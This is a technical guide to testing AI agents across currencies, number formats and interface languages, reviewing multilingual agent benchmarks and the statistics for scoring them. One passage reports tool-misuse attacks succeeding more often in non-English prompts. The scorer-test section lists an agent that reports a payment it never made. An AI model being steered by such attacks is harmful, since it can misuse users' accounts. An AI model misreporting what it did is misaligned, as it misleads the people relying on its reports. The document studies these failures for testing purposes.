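Some tests change the name of the currency and keep the numbers. Filling a pool at 0.1 dollars per cubic foot becomes filling it at 0.1 gourdes, the currency of Haiti, and the arithmetic is the same. This is a different test from converting at a stated rate, as the invoice shows:

| | Original | Relabelled in yen | Converted at 160 yen per euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 1,250 euros | 1,250 yen | 200,000 yen |
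| Value of the debt | 1,250 euros | 7.81 euros | 1,250 euros |
| Approval limit | 2,000 euros | 2,000 yen | 320,000 yen |
| Correct payment | 1,250 euros | 1,250 yen | 200,000 yen |

Changing only the currency label needs no exchange rate and can show whether a model handles an unfamiliar currency differently. But the tester has to relabel every amount in the task, including the approval limit. The new prices may also be unrealistic, such as 1,250 yen for an office printer, and an agent that stops to question such a price is behaving sensibly.

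Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Cultural Translation*, rewrote 1,198 GSM8K problems for six countries, including Haiti, Pakistan and Somalia. They replaced currencies, names, foods and places but kept every number. They tested 14 models and counted a problem as solved only if a model answered it correctly in all three attempts.

In one problem used by Karim and colleagues, filling a pool that measures 6 by 4 by 5 feet costs 0.1 dollars per cubic foot in the original and 0.1 gourdes in the Haitian version. The total is therefore 12 dollars or 12 gourdes. GPT-4o got the original right, but in the Haitian version it used a price of 1 gourde per cubic foot and answered 120. Karim and colleagues suggest that the model defaulted to a whole number because people rarely use fractions of a gourde.

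The punctuation is another possible explanation. The original problem gives the price as "$.1", while the Haitian version gives it as "HTG .1", with a space after the currency code and no zero before the decimal point. A model could read the decimal point as the end of an abbreviation. Writing 0.1 in both versions would show whether the currency or the punctuation was the cause.

Unit and currency mistakes were fairly rare, accounting for 746 (4%) of 18,887 wrong answers. That count covers answers to both the original American problems and the rewritten ones, so it doesn't show that relabelling caused more of these mistakes. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 0.7 percentage points lower on the Haitian version, a difference that chance could explain. Newer models have since replaced all 14 models tested.

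### Choices at a stated rate

Converting every price at the same rate should not change which of two products an agent chooses. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested this with hotel rooms in Hong Kong in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* Three models each chose one room from each of 240 pairs, which differed in price, view, floor, cancellation terms and other features. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much extra each model would pay for each feature. They then repeated the experiment with the prices converted to US dollars, at 0.13 US dollars per Hong Kong dollar.

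The estimates were mostly similar, and Reusens and colleagues conclude that the models are "rather robust" to the change. In US dollars, however, GPT-4o put a more extreme value on access to the hotel's club, and in one of two runs Llama 3.3 70B preferred lower floors to higher ones.

These estimates vary a lot even without a change of currency. Swapping the order of the two rooms in each pair lowered the amount Llama 3.3 70B would pay for a harbour view from 511 to 193 Hong Kong dollars. With this much variation, only a large effect of currency would have been noticeable. The study also compares averages and doesn't report how many of the 240 choices changed, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. A test of an agent that books rooms should count the bookings that differ between currencies and compare that number with how many differ between two runs in the same currency.

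### Cents, yen and fils

Payment software often takes an amount as a whole number of the currency's smallest unit, to avoid rounding errors. For the example invoice, the agent would send 125000, meaning 125,000 cents. A programmer who has only dealt with euros and dollars may write code that multiplies every amount by 100.

The yen has no smaller unit in use. At 160 yen per euro, the invoice is 200,000 yen, and the amount should be passed to the payment tool as 200000. Code that multiplies by 100 sends 20,000,000 yen, which is 125,000 euros. The approval limit won't catch this error if the agent checks it before the multiplication, because the amount is still 1,250 euros then, well under the limit.

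The Kuwaiti dinar produces the opposite mistake, an underpayment, because it divides into 1,000 fils. An invoice for 400 dinars should be sent to the tool as 400000 fils. The same code multiplies by 100 and sends 40000, so the supplier gets 40 dinars. The currency standard ISO 4217 lists the number of decimal places for each currency, so a program can look it up instead of assuming two.

A test that switches from euros to dollars won't reveal whether an agent assumes that every currency has two decimal places, because both of these do. The tester needs at least one currency without decimals, and preferably one with three. The scorer also has to read the amount from the payment record, because the agent's message may give the intended amount, such as 200,000 yen, even when the record shows a different one.

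An agent could still catch the mistake by reading the tool's confirmation, but agents often fail to correct their own errors. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) examined runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on two benchmarks of long tasks with tools. A second model judged that 84% of the runs contained at least one error, and that the agent later corrected only 19% of the faulty steps. The errors were of all kinds, and a stronger model would probably correct more of them. With payments, though, the correction may come too late, so the program should compare the amount and currency with the invoice before sending the money.

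## Interface language

Switching the interface language should not change the payment in the invoice example, but a single task can involve several languages. An Irish bookkeeper might write to the agent in English, use German accounting software and want the reply to the supplier written in German.

### The languages in one task

A tester can switch the language of five parts of a task independently. Other things tend to change along with each of them:

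| Part of the task | Invoice example | What tends to change with it |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Please pay this invoice" | Little, if the tester leaves the figures alone |
| Menus and screens | The button marked "Approve" or "Genehmigen" | Layout, reading direction, number and date formats |
| Tool descriptions | The text that explains the payment tool to the agent | The values the tool appears to accept |
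| Stored data | Supplier records and the company's payment rules | Names, addresses and currencies |
| Required reply | A message to the supplier | The notation that suits the reader |

Changing the system language usually also changes the number and date formats to that region's. German labels are often longer than English ones, so buttons grow or move. Arabic reverses the whole screen, so menus on the left move to the right. If an agent then fails, the cause could be the words, the formats or the position of a button, and evaluators can't tell which from the success rate alone.

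With two languages and five parts, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Switching one part at a time takes only five follow-up runs, but it misses cases where the effect of one switch depends on another.

### Switching the whole system

*macOSWorld* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) was an early test of this kind. Six agents attempted 202 tasks on Mac computers, such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet. Both the request and the system were in English, Chinese, Arabic, Japanese or Russian. Only 171 tasks exist in all five languages, partly because Apple's video editor has no Arabic version.

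On those 171 tasks, the agents' average success rate was 19.3% in English, 17.7% in Russian, 17.2% in Chinese, 15.8% in Japanese and 13.7% in Arabic. The Arabic score is 28.8% lower than the English one in relative terms, a difference of less than six percentage points. Anthropic's agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell from 44.4% in English to 31.6% in Arabic. OpenAI's agent fell from 33.3% in English to 28.1% in Arabic, but scored 39.2% in Russian.

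Layout probably explains part of the Arabic gap. Yang and colleagues saw Anthropic's agent click where a button would have been if the screen had not been mirrored. OpenAI's agent created a guest account in English, Chinese and Russian, but in Arabic it opened the App Store instead of the settings and never recovered. The agent's success on system and interface tasks fell from 41.4% in English to 13.8% in Arabic, while its success on file management rose from 27.6% to 37.9%. A general weakness in Arabic would have lowered both, although each category has only about 30 tasks.

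The researchers also gave OpenAI's agent English requests on systems in other languages, which is the bookkeeper's situation:

| System language | Request in English | Request in the system's language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Chinese | 29.8% | 33.3% |
| Arabic | 22.8% | 28.1% |
| Japanese | 31.0% | 35.1% |
| Russian | 32.2% | 39.2% |

Switching only the system to Arabic lowered scores by 10.5 points, and switching the request as well cut that drop by about half. An agent may find it easier to match the user's words to the menus when both are in Arabic. A test that always switches both would therefore underestimate how hard it is for an agent to help an English speaker whose software is in another language.

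Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise macOSWorld in *MPR-GUI* because its layouts and the steps needed to finish a task vary with the language. They collected matching phone screenshots in English, Chinese, French, Russian, Japanese and Thai, and asked models multiple-choice questions about each screenshot in its own language.

The gap remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro's weighted score was 88.0 in English, 82.9 in Chinese and 70.0 in Japanese, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 87.1 in English and 75.7 in Thai. Some of the largest drops were on questions about the relative positions of items, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.2% in English and 62.3% in Japanese. Because the screens matched, layout differences can't explain much of the gap. Chen and colleagues also shifted models' internal activity towards its pattern for the English version, which raised scores in the other languages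 by 6.5% on average. None of the six languages uses a mirrored screen layout, so the study can't show how much mirroring contributes to the Arabic gap. The models also only answered questions and didn't operate the phone.

### Translating only the request

*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) translated only the user's request into eleven languages, leaving the software, documents and tools in English. It used three existing benchmarks: MATH (difficult mathematics problems), SWE-Bench (fixing software bugs) and GAIA (web research). It ran each one first with an agent built for that kind of task, and then with GPT-5-mini as the model in every agent.

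| Benchmark | Change from English, original models | Change from English, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | −0.1 points | −0.9 points |
| SWE-Bench | −1.3 points | −0.3 points |
| GAIA | −12 points | −10 points |

Hofman and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of each task is ordinary language. Mathematics problems are largely formulas and software tasks largely code, which they did not translate, whereas almost all of a GAIA question needs translating. The agent they used for GAIA did no worse on the translated mathematics problems than on the originals, so the kind of task seems to matter more than the agent's design.

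The translators left every equation unchanged, so they never replaced a decimal point with a comma. The steady mathematics scores therefore don't show that agents can cope with foreign number formats.

Translating the request back into English before the agent started raised GAIA scores from 35.8% to 42.0%, compared with 47.4% for the original English. Some of the remaining gap may come from the translations, since native speakers judged about 6% of those they checked to be unanswerable.

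A fourth benchmark tested whether attackers could trick an agent into misusing its tools. With GPT-5-mini, attacks succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% on average in the other languages. If an agent has access to a bank account, a successful attack could be more serious than failing to finish some tasks.

### Translating the tools and data

In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) switched the language of several parts of a task in steps. They started from τ²-bench, an English benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company, and adapted it to Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. They left amounts, currencies and units unchanged, so notation can't account for the lower scores. The scores are the average share of attempts that reached the correct end state.

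| What the agent sees in the local language | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 |
| The conversation | 0.61 |
| Tool descriptions | 0.55 |
| The conversation, tool descriptions, company rules and data | 0.51 |

Translating only the conversation barely lowered scores. The apparent drop from translating tool descriptions is doubtful, because that average covers two models and the other averages cover three. The missing model seems to be Kimi-K2.5, which had the best English score, 0.75. The other two, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B, average about 0.56 in English, almost the same as the 0.55 with translated tools. Kimi-K2.5's results with translated tools, which are listed separately, average 0.78, slightly above its English score.

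In a further test, the researchers described some tools in English and others in up to four more languages. Mean success fell from 0.68 with English tools to 0.55 with the most mixed set, and most of the loss appeared as soon as a few descriptions were in Thai. The starting figure of 0.68 doesn't match the English average of about 0.56 for the two models tested, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B, so the true loss may be smaller.

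The drop with everything translated is more convincing because it appeared in all three models. Kimi-K2.5 fell from 0.75 to 0.61, and Qwen3-235B's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.59 to 0.25. The agent's most frequent mistakes were skipping a required action and breaking a company rule, each a little over 6 times per 100 of its turns. It put wrong values in tool calls less than once per 100 turns. Following a long set of rules in another language seems to have been harder than using the tools.

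The benchmark also makes tool calls easier than they might be in practice. If an agent enters a value in Thai, the software converts it to the English value the tool expects. This keeps results comparable between languages, but it hides the mistake of sending a tool a value in the wrong language.

### Gaps in newer models

*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako et al., 2026) adapted the same family of customer-service tasks to Japanese and tested newer models. It also replaced names and addresses and converted dollars to yen, so the test changes much more than language. The table shows how many points higher or lower each model scored in Japanese than in English, on tasks that needed no repair.

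| Model | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −9.8 | +2.9 | +5.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | −3.3 | −2.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −9.8 | −7.1 | −2.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −13.0 | −20.4 | −17.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −30.1 | −36.7 | −30.1 |

The strongest models have little or no gap, while small models still have large ones. The airline figures come from only 41 tasks, so a drop of 9.8 points is about four tasks.

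A large gap in this benchmark can have causes other than poor Japanese. Kimi-K3 lost 36.7 points on the shop tasks, at least partly because in Japanese it took the prompt's request for JSON output too literally and sent customers raw data instead of sentences. The simulated customers, played by another language model, also followed their instructions less closely in Japanese than in English.

Gaps are wider in languages with less training text. For *LOWAGENT*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six websites, including a shop, a railway ticket office and a government portal, in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. The table shows success in English and the difference from it, in points, for each other language.

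| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | −3.7 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | −7.3 | −6.6 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | −11.2 | −8.9 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.2% | −14.4 | −10.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | −16.0 | −11.6 | −12.7 | −34.5 |

A newer model doesn't always have a smaller gap. GPT-6 Luna had a larger gap than GPT-5.6 Luna in every language except Amharic. All the models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and they might do better at a higher one.

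Script, digits, currency and reading direction changed along with the language. The mirrored Urdu layout could not make the agents click in the wrong place, because in these tasks they read the text of each page and picked links by number. The Amharic sites kept Western digits, yet Amharic caused the largest losses for most models, so unfamiliar words or script are more likely causes than unfamiliar numerals. In one Bengali shopping task, the agent found the right kind of product but skipped the price filter and chose an item outside the user's price range.

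Neither study repeats macOSWorld's tasks, so they don't show whether the gap on Arabic screens has closed.

An agent can also work differently in another language. According to *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), GPT-5.4 made 21.6% more tool calls in other languages than in English, with increases of 41% in Hindi and 22% in German. All three agents in the comparison devoted a larger share of their calls to looking things up and a smaller share to making changes. The number of changes didn't necessarily fall, because the total number of calls can grow. Extra calls cost money, and an agent with a fixed limit on steps may run out before it makes a required change, such as a payment.

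### Right tool, wrong language

A Spanish speaker asks a food-ordering agent to add *pan sin gluten* to an order. The agent picks the correct tool but enters "gluten-free bread", which a Spanish menu doesn't contain. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, call this argument language mismatch. An argument is a value that an agent passes to a tool. In a mismatch, the tool and argument names are correct, but a value is in the wrong language.

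Researchers translated an English benchmark of tool calls into Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch. They translated values that came from the user's words, such as foods and descriptions, but left identifiers, names and fixed formats unchanged. In Spanish, Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from 2024, chose the right tool in 91.5% of cases but put all its text values in the expected language in only 52.3%. Training it on Spanish examples raised the second figure to 79.1% and the share of completely correct calls from 32.3% to 67.4%.

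These rates don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use, because Chauhan and colleagues kept only the 16% of cases that involved a translated value or in which a model had already made this mistake. Larger models did better. On a harder set of unfamiliar tools, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 used the expected language in 41.5% of cases and the 32-billion-parameter version in 60.5%.

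The study assumes that a value should be in the user's language unless the tool's documentation requires another. This works for the bread example but is a poor default for many other values. In one example, a user asks for a flight *mañana* (tomorrow), and the study treats "mañana" as the correct date and "tomorrow" as a mistake. Most booking systems would reject both and require a date such as 2026-03-05. A payment tool normally requires the currency code USD, whether the user writes "dollars" or *dólares*.

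### Which language is correct

The correct language for a value depends on who or what will read it. Suppose the bookkeeper's request changes from English to German while the software, records and supplier stay the same:

| Value | What determines its language | Effect of changing the request to German |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier number or other database key | The stored record | None |
| Status or currency code | The tool's list of accepted values | None |
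| Search term | The documents the agent is searching | None, unless the search works across languages |
| Message to the supplier | The supplier's language | None |
| Reply to the user | The user's language | The reply changes to German |

A database key has to match the stored record exactly. Yano and colleagues ran agents on a machine-translated Japanese version of their benchmark. Searches by name failed because the database kept customers' names in English spelling, while the simulated customers gave them in katakana, the Japanese script for foreign words. An agent can't always convert a name back, because "Emma" and "Ema" look the same in katakana, so it should ask for the spelling or an order number. Some tools in this version also had Japanese descriptions but accepted only English values, which is one way translation can make a task unsolvable.

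If a company's archive is in German, an agent looking for a printer invoice should find it by searching for *Drucker* (printer), but may find nothing with "printer". The supplier's name could work as well as *Drucker*, so a tester should check which document the agent found and ignore the words it searched for.

A message to a German supplier should be in German even if the user writes in English. If the tester replaces the German supplier with a French one, the message should change to French. The tester has to specify the reader's language in the task or in a record the agent can find, because otherwise writing in the user's language is a reasonable choice.

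### The language of the reply

Models do worse when the reply must be in a different language from the rest of the task than when the instruction or source text is. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, tested 20 models with all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese for the instruction, the source text and the reply. Each model answered 90 short questions in every combination. An answer counted as successful only if it was correct and in the requested language and form.

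| Role | English | Spanish | Chinese | Difference between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.018 |
| Source text | 0.729 | 0.758 | 0.750 | 0.029 |
| Reply | 0.819 | 0.711 | 0.706 | 0.113 |

When the instruction, source text and reply were all in the same language, the models succeeded 82.9% of the time. Success fell to 79.5% when only the instruction was in a different language, 74.6% when only the source text was, and 69.4% when only the reply was. When all three were in different languages, the success rate was 70.5%, no worse than when only the reply differed.

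The scoring was so strict about stray English that a Chinese reply containing "Room 327" failed, even though readers would understand it. When Zhan and colleagues rescored a subset of the answers more leniently, the success rate in Spanish rose from 55.0% to 63.7%, but the rate in Chinese barely changed. Both remained far below the 90.3% for English replies in the same subset.

The models answered once and had no tools, so these results apply more directly to an agent's messages than to its actions. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar tendency in agents. The agents used the local language in 75 to 82% of their turns when only the conversation was in that language, and in 92 to 98% when the tools, rules and data were too. Most slips were into English.

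The drop in success from switching the reply language almost disappears when the answer is a time, a number or a name. Zhan and colleagues measured 74.3% success for English replies and 74.6% for Chinese ones on questions about the latest valid value after a series of corrections, such as a new deadline. An agent that pays an invoice and writes to a German supplier is therefore more likely to use the wrong language in the letter than to enter the wrong amount in the payment form.

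## Building the tests and scoring them

A tester who writes each version of a task by hand can easily change an amount by mistake when changing its notation. It is safer to store the values once and have a program write every version from them. The stored values also supply the answer key.

### The procedure

1. Store every value in canonical form with its unit or currency. For the example task, these are 1250.00 EUR, 2026-03-04 and 22.95 kg. Record the correct end state beside them, and note which fields should stay the same and which should convert.
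2. Generate each notation from the stored values, using a formatting program with an explicit locale.
3. Change one convention at a time, then try combinations.
4. Confirm that each version is still solvable and that the agent can work out the convention from material within its reach.
5. Run the source task, each follow-up version, and the source task again. Start every run from the same files and accounts.
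6. Read the end states from the records and put them in canonical form.
7. Compare them field by field, and check that the agent has changed nothing else.

In the second step, a formatting program works better than search-and-replace. Replacing every comma in 1,250.00 with a point, and then every point with a comma, gives 1,250,00, which is not a number in either convention. Search-and-replace would also alter an invoice number such as 2026.104. A program can read each generated string back and compare it with the stored value, but a string would pass that check if the same wrong locale were used to write and read it, so someone who knows the notation should look at a few examples.

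The five changes in the invoice example make ten pairs, or 32 combinations in all, counting the one with no changes. Results for single changes may not predict what happens when several occur together. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, translated from English into Chinese three documents that a customer-service agent reads. Success rose by 9.6 points with only the tool descriptions translated, 5.1 with only the company rules and 5.2 with only the error messages. Those gains add up to almost 20 points, but translating all three documents raised success by 5.6. The comparison mixes runs from different periods, so part of the mismatch may have another cause.

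A person can check that a version is solvable by attempting it with only the material the agent will have and pointing to whatever shows which convention applies. Vague instructions also make agents less consistent. When Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, rewrote the instructions for computer tasks to state what counted as success, the share of tasks that a GPT-5 agent solved in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%.

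The tester should alternate source and follow-up runs instead of finishing one set before starting the other. Zheng and colleagues list model updates and changes in the provider's systems among the reasons results vary. If an update arrives between the two sets, its effect will look like an effect of the change in notation.

Scoring has to include runs that break down. Yano and colleagues found that the English benchmark they adapted excluded attempts in which the agent kept returning empty or malformed output. On its airline tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% with those attempts excluded and 28.7% when they counted as failures. A locale test with the same rule would drop the runs in which unfamiliar notation caused the agent to break down.

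### Repeating the source task unchanged

Agents often get different results on the same task. In an expense reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent ten times on 500 programming tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst overall score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token, did not remove the variation. The remaining causes include small rounding differences in the hardware and the way a server groups requests.

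If an agent completes a task with probability p, two unchanged runs give different results with probability

2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.9, that is 18%. A set of 100 such tasks would produce about 18 disagreements even if the tester changed nothing.

Repeating the unchanged source task shows how much an agent's results vary from run to run. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared three runs in an unchanged environment with three runs of which two had cosmetic changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of tasks every time in the unchanged set and 55.7% in the other, a drop of 20 tasks, which is more than chance would easily explain. Without the unchanged runs, a tester might have blamed the cosmetic changes for every task that the agent solved only sometimes. In both sets, Kimi 2.5 solved about 36% of tasks every time, so its unreliability had little to do with the changes.

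Skipping this control can lead to wrong conclusions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* compared several ways of training a model to reason in Greek before checking how much the results varied by chance. Retraining one version with only the random seed changed then moved its score by 7.7 points, more than any of the differences being interpreted. This overturned five conclusions that had already been written down.

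### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once in the source notation and once with the number notation changed:

| | Follow-up passes | Follow-up fails |
|---|---|---|
| Source passes | 80 | 12 |
| Source fails | 4 | 4 |

Accuracy falls from 92% to 84%. One common way to report this is the ratio of the two, 84/92 = 0.91. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses such a ratio for changes to an agent's environment and caps it at 1:

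R = min(changed accuracy ÷ original accuracy, 1)

Because R is capped at 1, it doesn't show improvements. If the 12 and the 4 in the table were swapped, accuracy would rise from 84% to 92%, but R would be 1, the same as if every task had kept its result.

The ratio also leaves out how many tasks changed in each direction. On a set of 100 tasks, accuracy would fall from 92% to 84% if the agent failed eight tasks it had passed with the original notation, or if it failed 16 of those but passed eight it had previously failed. The first result is much stronger evidence that the new notation makes the agent less accurate.

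McNemar's test uses the tasks whose result changed, 16 in this case. If the notation makes no difference, each of them is equally likely to pass only in the source run or only in the follow-up run, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test adds up the chances of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4:

p = 2 × [C(16,0) + C(16,1) + C(16,2) + C(16,3) + C(16,4)] / 2¹⁶ = 2 × 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.077

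C(16,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 16. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so the drop is not significant at the usual 5% level. The probability would be 0.8% for eight losses and no gains, and 15% for 16 losses and eight gains.

The exact test gives fewer false alarms than its threshold allows. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios where there was no real difference. With a threshold of 5%, the rate never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend a variant called mid-p, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from p. In the example, that probability is 1,820/65,536, or 0.028, which lowers p to 0.049. The tester should choose the test before seeing the results, since p for this drop is just above the threshold with the exact test and just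 below it with mid-p. Either way, the evidence is suggestive and more runs are needed.

Testing several conventions also produces more false alarms. With five independent tests at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. The Bonferroni correction, which *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) applies to its ten comparisons, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so five tests would each use a threshold of 1%. Pooling five notations of one invoice as if they were independent tasks would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

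### Why repeated runs help

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* points out that McNemar's test does not show how much the results would change on a rerun. Suppose that in the example, two runs of the unchanged source tasks disagree on 12 of them, six in each direction. The 16 disagreements after the notation change are then hardly more than a rerun alone produces. If the unchanged runs disagree on only two tasks, 16 is far more than a rerun produces, and the notation probably matters even though the gains partly cancel out the losses.

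Repeated runs also make the estimate of the drop more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between runs of one task from the variation between tasks. For N tasks with K runs of each version, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

SE = √[(V_task + V_run/K) / N]

V_task measures how much the true effect of the notation varies from task to task, and V_run how much the results vary by chance. In the example, the total variance of the differences is 0.154. If the unchanged runs disagree on 12 of 100 tasks, V_run is about 0.12, assuming that the follow-up runs vary equally. That leaves 0.034 for V_task:

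| Runs per version | Standard error | An 8-point drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 points | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 points | 3.3 |
| No limit | 1.8 points | 4.4 |

The last row shows the limit of what repetition can do. Beyond that, the tester needs more tasks.

Wang's measurements suggest that repeating runs is usually worthwhile, because chance variation between runs tends to exceed the variation between questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions, two models typically have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing their results question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. A locale test compares one model with itself, so comparing question by question should help at least as much.

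Repeated runs also help show which tasks the notation affects. A task that passes all five runs in the source notation and none in the follow-up is worth investigating, but a drop from four passes to three probably isn't. With several runs per task, the tester can apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use alongside McNemar's. It ranks tasks by how much their number of successes changed, then compares the gains with the losses.

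### What a wrong value reveals

When a follow-up run ends with a wrong number, dividing it by the correct one often points to the cause:

| Wrong result | Found ÷ correct | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 euros instead of 1,250 | 0.001 | A thousands separator read as a decimal one |
| 125,000 euros instead of 1,250 | 100 | A dropped decimal comma, or cents sent as euros |
| 50.60 kg instead of 22.95 kg | About 2.2046 | Pounds entered as kilograms |
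| 10.41 kg instead of 22.95 kg | About 0.4536 | Pounds converted to kilograms twice |
| 1,250 dollars instead of 1,375 | 0.909 | No currency conversion |
| 1,136 dollars instead of 1,375 | 0.826 | Division by the exchange rate instead of multiplication |
| 3 April instead of 4 March | Not applicable | Day and month swapped |

Medical researchers clean their data in a similar way. *A framework for conducting GWAS using repeated measures data*, a study of genetics and childhood weight, used a program that compares each measurement with others from the same person and flags likely unit errors, such as pounds recorded as kilograms. *Modelling predictive gender- and gestation-specific weight reference centiles for preterm infants* corrected weights that were very likely ten times too large or too small. The researchers had to infer the true weights, whereas a tester already knows the correct value.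 A tester should also record the likely cause of an error without correcting the value, because the supplier has still received the wrong amount.

Some error factors have more than one possible cause. A payment that is 100 times too large could come from a dropped decimal comma or from confusing euros with cents. The tester can tell these apart by using a price with three decimals, such as 1,759 euros per litre of petrol in German notation. Dropping the comma multiplies this price by 1,000, while confusing euros with cents still multiplies it by 100.

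The due date in the invoice example has a similar weakness. An agent that read 4 March correctly but added a 30-day payment period by mistake would pay on 3 April, the same day as an agent that swapped the day and month. A due date of 7 March avoids this, because the swapped date, 3 July, is 118 days later.

The record of the agent's tool calls shows where the value changed. If the agent sent 1250 and the account shows 1.25, the payment tool misread the number. If the agent sent 1.25, the mistake happened earlier, either when the agent read the invoice or in a program it wrote.

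One wrong value may be off by a particular factor by coincidence, but many values off by the same factor almost certainly share a cause. The agent isn't always at fault, because the answer key or the scorer can also be wrong.

### Correct answers that fail

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) investigated why an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed most of the tasks in a data-processing benchmark. One task asked for each country's "GNP growth rate", the growth of its national income. The agent wrote the rates as fractions and the answer key had percentages, so all 178 of the agent's values were exactly 100 times smaller than the key's. For Aruba, the agent gave 0.0441 and the key had 4.41. The task didn't specify which format to use, but the scorer failed the whole column.

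Of the 660 columns that didn't match the key, 156 were correct results that the scorer had rejected for reasons like this. Zanoli and colleagues changed the scorer to accept equivalent formats, which raised the share of tables that passed from 22.7% to 30.1%. Three engineers then judged a sample of columns without knowing how either scorer had marked them. They accepted all 20 sampled columns that the old scorer had rejected and the new one had accepted. They also accepted seven of the 15 that both scorers had rejected, so the new scorer may still be too strict.

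Accepting both fractions and percentages is reasonable for a growth rate with no stated unit. But in a locale test, a general rule that ignores factors of 100 would accept a payment of 125,000 euros when the correct amount is 1,250. Stating the unit in the task and keeping the scorer strict is safer.

The Greek study's scorer had a bug that matters more for locale tests. It read Greek thousands separators as decimal points, so it failed correct answers such as 17.500. It also removed decimal commas, turning 3,5 into 35, so it could have passed 3,5 when the correct answer was 35. The researchers found the bug only when they checked the code before using it to train a model, and they reported it in August 2026.

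The scorer misread thousands separators in only five of 1,100 answers (0.45%), too few to change any conclusion in the study. But only six answers used Greek thousands separators, and the scorer got five of them wrong. In a locale test, most follow-up answers might use that notation while the source answers don't. The scorer would then mark correct answers wrong only in the follow-up runs, and the results would look the same as if the agent couldn't read Greek numbers.

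### Tasks that localisation breaks

Even a perfect scorer is no use if the task has no solution. When Yano and colleagues adapted 278 customer-service tasks to Japanese, they had to modify 27 because localisation had made them unsolvable or changed their character. In 24 of these, the problem was the customer's name. In English, the simulated customer could work out the full name from a user ID or an email address. The Japanese version wrote names in kanji, which can't be worked out from Latin letters, so the researchers added the name to the customer's instructions.

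Other problems came from geography. One customer lived in Princeton, so the airports in Newark and Philadelphia were equally convenient. The researchers replaced these with Japanese airports that had no suitable town between them, so they removed the detail. They also converted prices at 150 yen per dollar and rounded them to whole yen. As with the parcel's weight, a tester who rounds prices should check that no value has moved across a limit.

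Yano and colleagues inspected the tasks and ran each airline and shop task three times with one model, GLM-5.2, to find any that had been faulty from the start. They looked closely at any task the model failed at least twice. Of the 164 tasks, 18 had missing details, wrong prices or incorrect answer keys. They acknowledge that some faults may remain, because the model can pass a faulty task if it happens to make the choice in the answer key. Using a second model would reduce that risk.

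For a locale test, the source version should go through the same check. A task that is impossible in both notations is counted in the "neither" cell of the table and only wastes runs, but a task that is impossible only in the follow-up counts as evidence against the agent.

### Testing the scorer in both directions

Before running any agent, the tester should give the scorer results whose correct verdicts are already known. Right answers in each notation have to pass, and plausible wrong ones have to fail. For an invoice of 1,250 euros due on 4 March, a short set could look like this:

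| Result given to the scorer | Correct verdict | Fault that a wrong verdict exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The complete reference solution | Pass | An error in the answer key or the comparison |
| 1250 or 1250.00 euros in the payment record | Pass | Comparing text instead of values |
| "1.250,00 €" in a German letter | Pass | Reading only English notation |
| "€1,250.00" in an English letter | Pass | Reading only German notation |
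| 1.25 euros | Fail | Misreading separators |
| 12500 euros | Fail | Accepting a number inside a longer one |
| 1250 US dollars | Fail | Ignoring the currency |
| Payment on 3 April | Fail | Accepting either date order |
| No payment, but a message that reports one | Fail | Trusting the message over the record |

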